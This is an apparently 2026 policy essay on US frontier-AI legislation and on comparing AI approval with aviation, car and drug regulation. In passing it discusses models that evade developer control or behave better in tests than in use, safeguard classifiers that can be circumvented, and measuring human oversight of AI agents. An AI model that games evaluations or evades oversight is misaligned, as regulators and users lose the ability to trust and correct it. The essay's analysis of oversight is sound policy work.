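In the United States, political demand has started to produce deadlines for safety work as well as for access. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord that initially had no deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration's task force agreed on 3 December to the first deadlines. Each company must hire an external safety auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

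The accord adds an auditor, but the company chooses and hires it. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

Anthropic had separately been promoting its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

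Independent evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He may well be right, given how freely the government had used export controls in June. Anthropic could reply that it had wanted those powers to have clear limits, and had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

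### Three bills before Congress

The main proposals in Congress in December went further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although in September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would.

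Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In July, ARI complained that the bill let developers decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat, and that it would override state laws immediately while the private auditing system took years to set up. The revised bill is stricter and addresses both complaints. The summer's incidents also came between the two versions, so the changes may not be due to the campaigners alone. The revision may have lost the bill some political support, since Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new one.

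Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the verification. This would reverse the present default, because a model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing. Companies that now lobby against review would then have to lobby for it to be quick. Hashim and his colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. It would also create the licensing system that the June order deliberately did not authorize.

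The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest change to who checks AI models. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments on the text. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a developer may use a model for its own research long before releasing it. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

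It is also the only one of the three that would directly address the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Pacing the Frontier had called for tools of this kind, but as part of an international effort, while the bill would bind only companies subject to American law.

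Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

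Some of that delay may be unavoidable, because the government would have to compete with AI companies for evaluators. The US Tech Force, a federal program to recruit technical staff, had hired ten people in its first six months.

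## Where the comparison between aircraft, cars and advanced AI holds

Much of the 2026 debate over AI rules has drawn on comparisons with older industries. On 6 May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that new models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other White House officials objected, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes, and the June order kept testing voluntary. Also in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed FAA-style regulation for them.

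The argument from history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators of aircraft and cars faced pressure much like the pressure over AI.
2. Certain practices limited the harm that this pressure did.
3. Advanced AI resembles aircraft and cars in the respects that made those practices work.
4. Governments should therefore adopt the same practices for AI.

The pressure looks similar, since competing firms, impatient customers and legislators with deadlines appear in both histories. It is harder to show that the practices limited the harm, because nobody can rerun the approval of the Trident or TCAS without them. The claim that AI resembles aircraft is the most doubtful, even though the argument requires AI to share only the features on which each practice depended.

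### A product that stays the same

An aviation authority approves a design, and the manufacturer builds copies of it. Downer's account of aviation's safety record depends on those designs changing slowly. Drug regulators approve a molecule, which is even easier to define. Carpenter and Ezell think a frontier model is much harder to define. Developers and customers can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and would struggle to pool evidence because an incident with one version may reveal little about another.

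The FAA certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model is not tied to a particular product, so the comparison fits a finished application, such as a system for reading medical scans, better than the model it uses. Cars are a closer precedent here than airliners because Tesla changes its driving software after approval, much as AI developers update their models after release.

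Approval at release may also come too late for AI, because someone could steal a model before it is released. A failed drug, by contrast, can sit on a shelf without much danger.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI regulation with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. AI regulators do lack an agreed number, but the contrast overstates aviation's reliance on one. For the A320's software, regulators relied on the development process instead. AI regulators have no comparably settled way of developing a model to rely on.

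Legislators can at least define the outcome they want to prevent. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophe by the same casualty and dollar figures as Anthropic's draft bill. But a tester can't learn from this definition how likely a given model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that with AI, people may be unable to estimate the probability of a known danger and may fail to think of some dangers at all. Drug reviewers, by contrast, know to check for liver damage and have decades of data on it. Financial regulators ran stress tests on banks before 2008 but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead a model to behave better in tests than in use, a problem jet engines don't have. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to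 measure in AI than about an airworthiness standard.

### Who gets hurt, and who finds out

When an airliner crashes, the airline's own customers are on board, which adds to the concern for reputation that Hunt described. Businesses also suffer when a model they use makes mistakes, so they have reason to avoid unreliable ones. But a model that helps someone build a biological weapon may be doing what its user wants, and the victims may never have used it. Pressure from customers therefore gives a developer much less reason to prevent that kind of harm.

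Harm from advanced AI may also spread further than harm from an aircraft accident. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that aviation accidents are usually more localized than, for example, a toxic chemical released into the air and water. Carpenter and Ezell think this wider spread makes common international rules more important for AI than for medicines. Amodei himself expects the comparison with airplanes to hold only for a while. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules.

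Aviation also learns much from its accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this requires keeping airlines, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier AI developers to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These reports are useful, but they are a poor substitute for an outside investigation. Some AI incidents could be easier to investigate than a plane crash because the developer may have a complete record of what the model wrote, but others may leave no evidence linking the harm to a model, especially if the attacker ran a copy privately.

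### Waiting for approval and judging the evidence

While a regulator examines a new model, most people can keep using the old one, much as airlines could have kept flying with three-person crews. Waiting is less safe for people defending computer systems, because attackers may get a model comparable to the new one from another company or country.

The regulator's limited ability to judge the evidence is a bigger weakness. American bank regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators from each bank every quarter, and in 2022 the country had over 60,000 bank examiners. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing similar for AI. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests. Companies promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

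Few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, and training one takes so much computing power that data center operators can notice it. This helps regulators, because a few large developers are much easier to watch than hundreds of small ones. Cheaper training could erode this advantage.

### Why approval might still become workable

Carpenter and Ezell think the main obstacles to approving AI models the way governments approve drugs are enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe. They still find approval plausible because drug regulation also began without what it needed. The 1906 American law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but did not require review before sale. That requirement came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. European regulators, who had been more lenient,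 moved toward American standards. Governments could similarly learn what to test from lighter rules for AI, such as reporting duties.

The drawback of learning gradually is that the lessons may come from disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States began requiring review of drugs before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Carpenter and Ezell accept that gradual learning works badly if the first serious harm is hard to recover from.

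Aviation industry leaders pushed for federal certification in 1926 because they thought the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without it. But they had yet to persuade the public to fly, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users and therefore need government approval less.

### What aircraft engineers would ask of AI developers

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers establish that a critical system is safe. They first describe the system's surroundings and what it should do there. They look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work and verify that the finished system matches the specification. Finally, they assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that this evidence justifies using the system.

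According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the problems behind modern aircraft accidents have been in the requirements, and no such accident has come from a failure in verification. Their example is MCAS, where nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

AI developers do not know where customers will use a general-purpose model, so they cannot confidently list its hazards. They also do not understand in detail how a trained model works, which makes it hard to verify. They therefore rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give "very low confidence". They suggest studying representative applications in detail and surrounding the model with guards, simpler components that check its behavior and that engineers can verify thoroughly.

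A guard works well when checking is much easier than doing the task. A few measurements of temperature and pressure can show whether a nuclear reactor is within safe limits, and a simple program can stop an AI agent from spending more than $500 or connecting to a forbidden network. But recognizing a disguised request for help with a weapon takes a good understanding of language, so the guard is usually another trained model, like the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5. The classifier probably makes the system safer, but nobody can verify it in the way Bloomfield and Rushby want.

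### The case against approval before release

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval would delay large benefits. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying a general-purpose model could be worse because the delay would affect the whole economy, and that models often last only 10 to 15 months. It also argues that requiring approval for a system that produces speech may violate the US Constitution, a problem that aircraft regulators never had.

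Another objection is that approval favors established companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive delays. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) warned that large developers would help write the rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs. When Amodei called for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

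Size thresholds answer part of this objection. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups or universities would meet these thresholds. But Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and the rules might then have to cover smaller developers.

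The best reply to concerns about delay is that users keep the previous model while they wait. If approval takes a month for every new model and development continues in the meantime, users are always a month behind. That is a loss, but a much smaller one than going without a heart drug for years. Some of the harms that approval might prevent would be permanent.

Delaying a model's release for testing is justified only if the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose a month's delay does 1 unit of harm, a disaster does 10,000, and one model in 1,000 would cause a disaster. Ignoring false alarms, a test that catches half of the dangerous models prevents an average of 5 units of harm per model, which is more than the delay causes. A test that catches only one in 20 prevents 0.5 units, which is less. Critics who doubt the tests therefore have a stronger argument than critics who point only to the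 delay.

Even some opponents of approval want a law. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute urges Congress to replace the administration's improvised reviews with a process that has clear limits.

### Five practices and what they would need

The FAA and industry skipped tests of TCAS because the law set a date for installing it. A law on AI should therefore specify the evidence required as well as the date. This would work only if testers had measurements that predict real harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules gave much more detail on overriding state law than on measuring risk. Legislators could start modestly by setting a minimum number of hours for independent testers to attack a model's safeguards and requiring reports of how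 often they succeed.

Automatic landing offers a precedent for widening the use of advanced AI in stages. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI let a small group of trusted partners use GPT-5.6 during its delay, and the model was cleared for a broad launch in July. Staging works if early use reveals the faults that would matter later, and if the developer can still withdraw the model. Trusted partners may well discover that a model deletes files by mistake, but they are unlikely to show what criminals would do with it, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the model won't be misused. A developer also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

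Driver assistance and MCAS both show the danger of relying on human supervision without measuring how well it works. This is probably the lesson that applies best to advanced AI, because it is about people more than machines. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 changes a day to a company's software, 1% of them harmful, and human reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful change still gets through every day. The company can estimate the 90% by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find, and should repeat the test after several months, when the reviewers have come to trust the agent. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own.

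The 737 MAX shows why the people who check safety should be kept apart from the sales schedule. For AI, this requires enough qualified people outside the developers, with access to the models and unpublished test results. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic's proposal suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay them. Lawfare describes another option, an industry regulator under federal supervision, like the one for American stockbrokers. Google and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, have supported this idea. Such a regulator might hire experts more easily than a government agency would, but the industry would again be closely involved in the checking, as it was when the FAA delegated work to Boeing.

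The FAA published its conditions for the A320 before the aircraft arrived, which helped outsiders to challenge them. In the Fable 5 dispute, by contrast, White House officials made their demand after the model's release. They at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Officials would probably have discovered this sooner if they had published the demand for comment. To publish a useful standard in advance, however, they must know roughly what the next model will be able to do. They would also have to keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

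### A model that changes every four weeks

R Street objected in 2023 that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished. Any rule that specifies what evidence is required has to address this problem.

Suppose a company updates its model every four weeks and a full evaluation takes six weeks. The regulator could require a short automated test of dangerous capabilities for every update, and a full evaluation only when the score has risen by 10%. If the model now completes 30% of the test's tasks, a score of 33% would trigger a full evaluation.

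Whether an update triggers a full evaluation depends on which version the regulator compares it with. If each update raises the score by 3% and the regulator compares it with the previous update, none triggers a full evaluation, even though the model completes 44% of the tasks after 13 updates, or about a year. If the regulator instead compares each update with the last version that had a full evaluation, the fourth update reaches 33.8% and triggers another. This would lead to about three full evaluations a year, and customers could keep using the previous update during each one.

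The first of these comparisons has the same flaw as the 737 MAX procedure, which dealt with changes one at a time. Anthropic's proposal could share this flaw. It would require a new system card (a published account of a model's tests and capabilities) when a model is "materially more capable" than any the company has already deployed, and a series of small updates might never meet that condition. But Anthropic also proposed a risk report at least every six months, which should show the accumulated change. In this example, the score would have reached about 36% by then.

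The short test has to be large enough to detect the change. Distinguishing a 33% success rate from a 30% one with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 separate tasks per version, and the test would still miss a real improvement of that size about half the time. Using the same tasks for both versions would reduce the number needed. The test should also repeat the attacks that defeated earlier safeguards, because an update can weaken a safeguard without making the model more capable.

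The score must also be a good guide to the danger. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. They can check the link between tumor shrinkage and survival against years of medical records. AI regulators would have to build such a record from full evaluations and incident reports, and revise the short test when it proved misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to update their assurance cases frequently, and think software could automate much of this by adding new test results.

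If progress sped up so that each update raised the score by 12%, every update would trigger a six-week evaluation, and a single team of evaluators could handle only eight or nine of the 13 updates each year. The company would have to release fewer updates, pay for more evaluators or persuade the regulator to accept a shorter evaluation.
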